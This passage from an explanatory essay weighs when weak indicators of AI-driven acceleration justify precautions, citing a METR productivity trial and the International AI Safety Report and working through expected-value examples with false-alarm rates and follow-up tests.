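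An indicator based on workers' impressions can even show a speedup when work has slowed down. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools are far better now, but the trial is still a reason to check surveys against measured output.

### Acting on weak alarms

A weak alarm can still justify action if a miss would be harmful enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

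Suppose taking precautions means losing 1 unit but prevents a loss of 4 if an acceleration is under way. Precautions are worthwhile if the probability of an acceleration is above 1/4. At the starting probability of 20%, their average net benefit is −0.2 units (0.2 × 4 − 1). After one alarm from a detector that catches every acceleration and has a 38% false-alarm rate, the probability is 40% and the average net benefit is about 0.6 units. Acting on the alarm is therefore the right decision, even though 60% of such alarms are false.

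The same calculation limits the argument for acting on a weak alarm, because a large enough preventable loss justifies precautions even without one. If precautions prevented a loss of 10 times their cost, they would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%. The starting probability is 20%, and with a hit rate of 60% it becomes 28% after an alarm and 14% after none. Precautions would be justified in either case, so the detector would not change the decision. It is useful only if the prevented loss is between about 3.5 and 7 times the cost of precautions.

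Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case. Precautions use resources that could go elsewhere, and badly designed rules can entrench large companies, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Taken to extremes, an appeal to catastrophic losses could justify almost any spending. The calculation above is therefore only as reliable as its estimates of the drawbacks of precautions and the harm they prevent, both of which are much less certain than the detector's false-alarm rate.

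Sarma and colleagues also caution against treating indicators as trip wires that trigger automatic responses, because it is hard to specify in advance what a threshold will mean. A smaller first response is to investigate. In the example with a prevented loss of 4, suppose a follow-up test is independent of the detector, catches 80% of real accelerations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Taking precautions only if this test is also positive raises the average gain after an alarm from about 0.6 to 0.9 units, before subtracting the cost of the test. The test is worthwhile if it costs less than about a third as much as the precautions and finishes before the delay makes the precautions much less effective.
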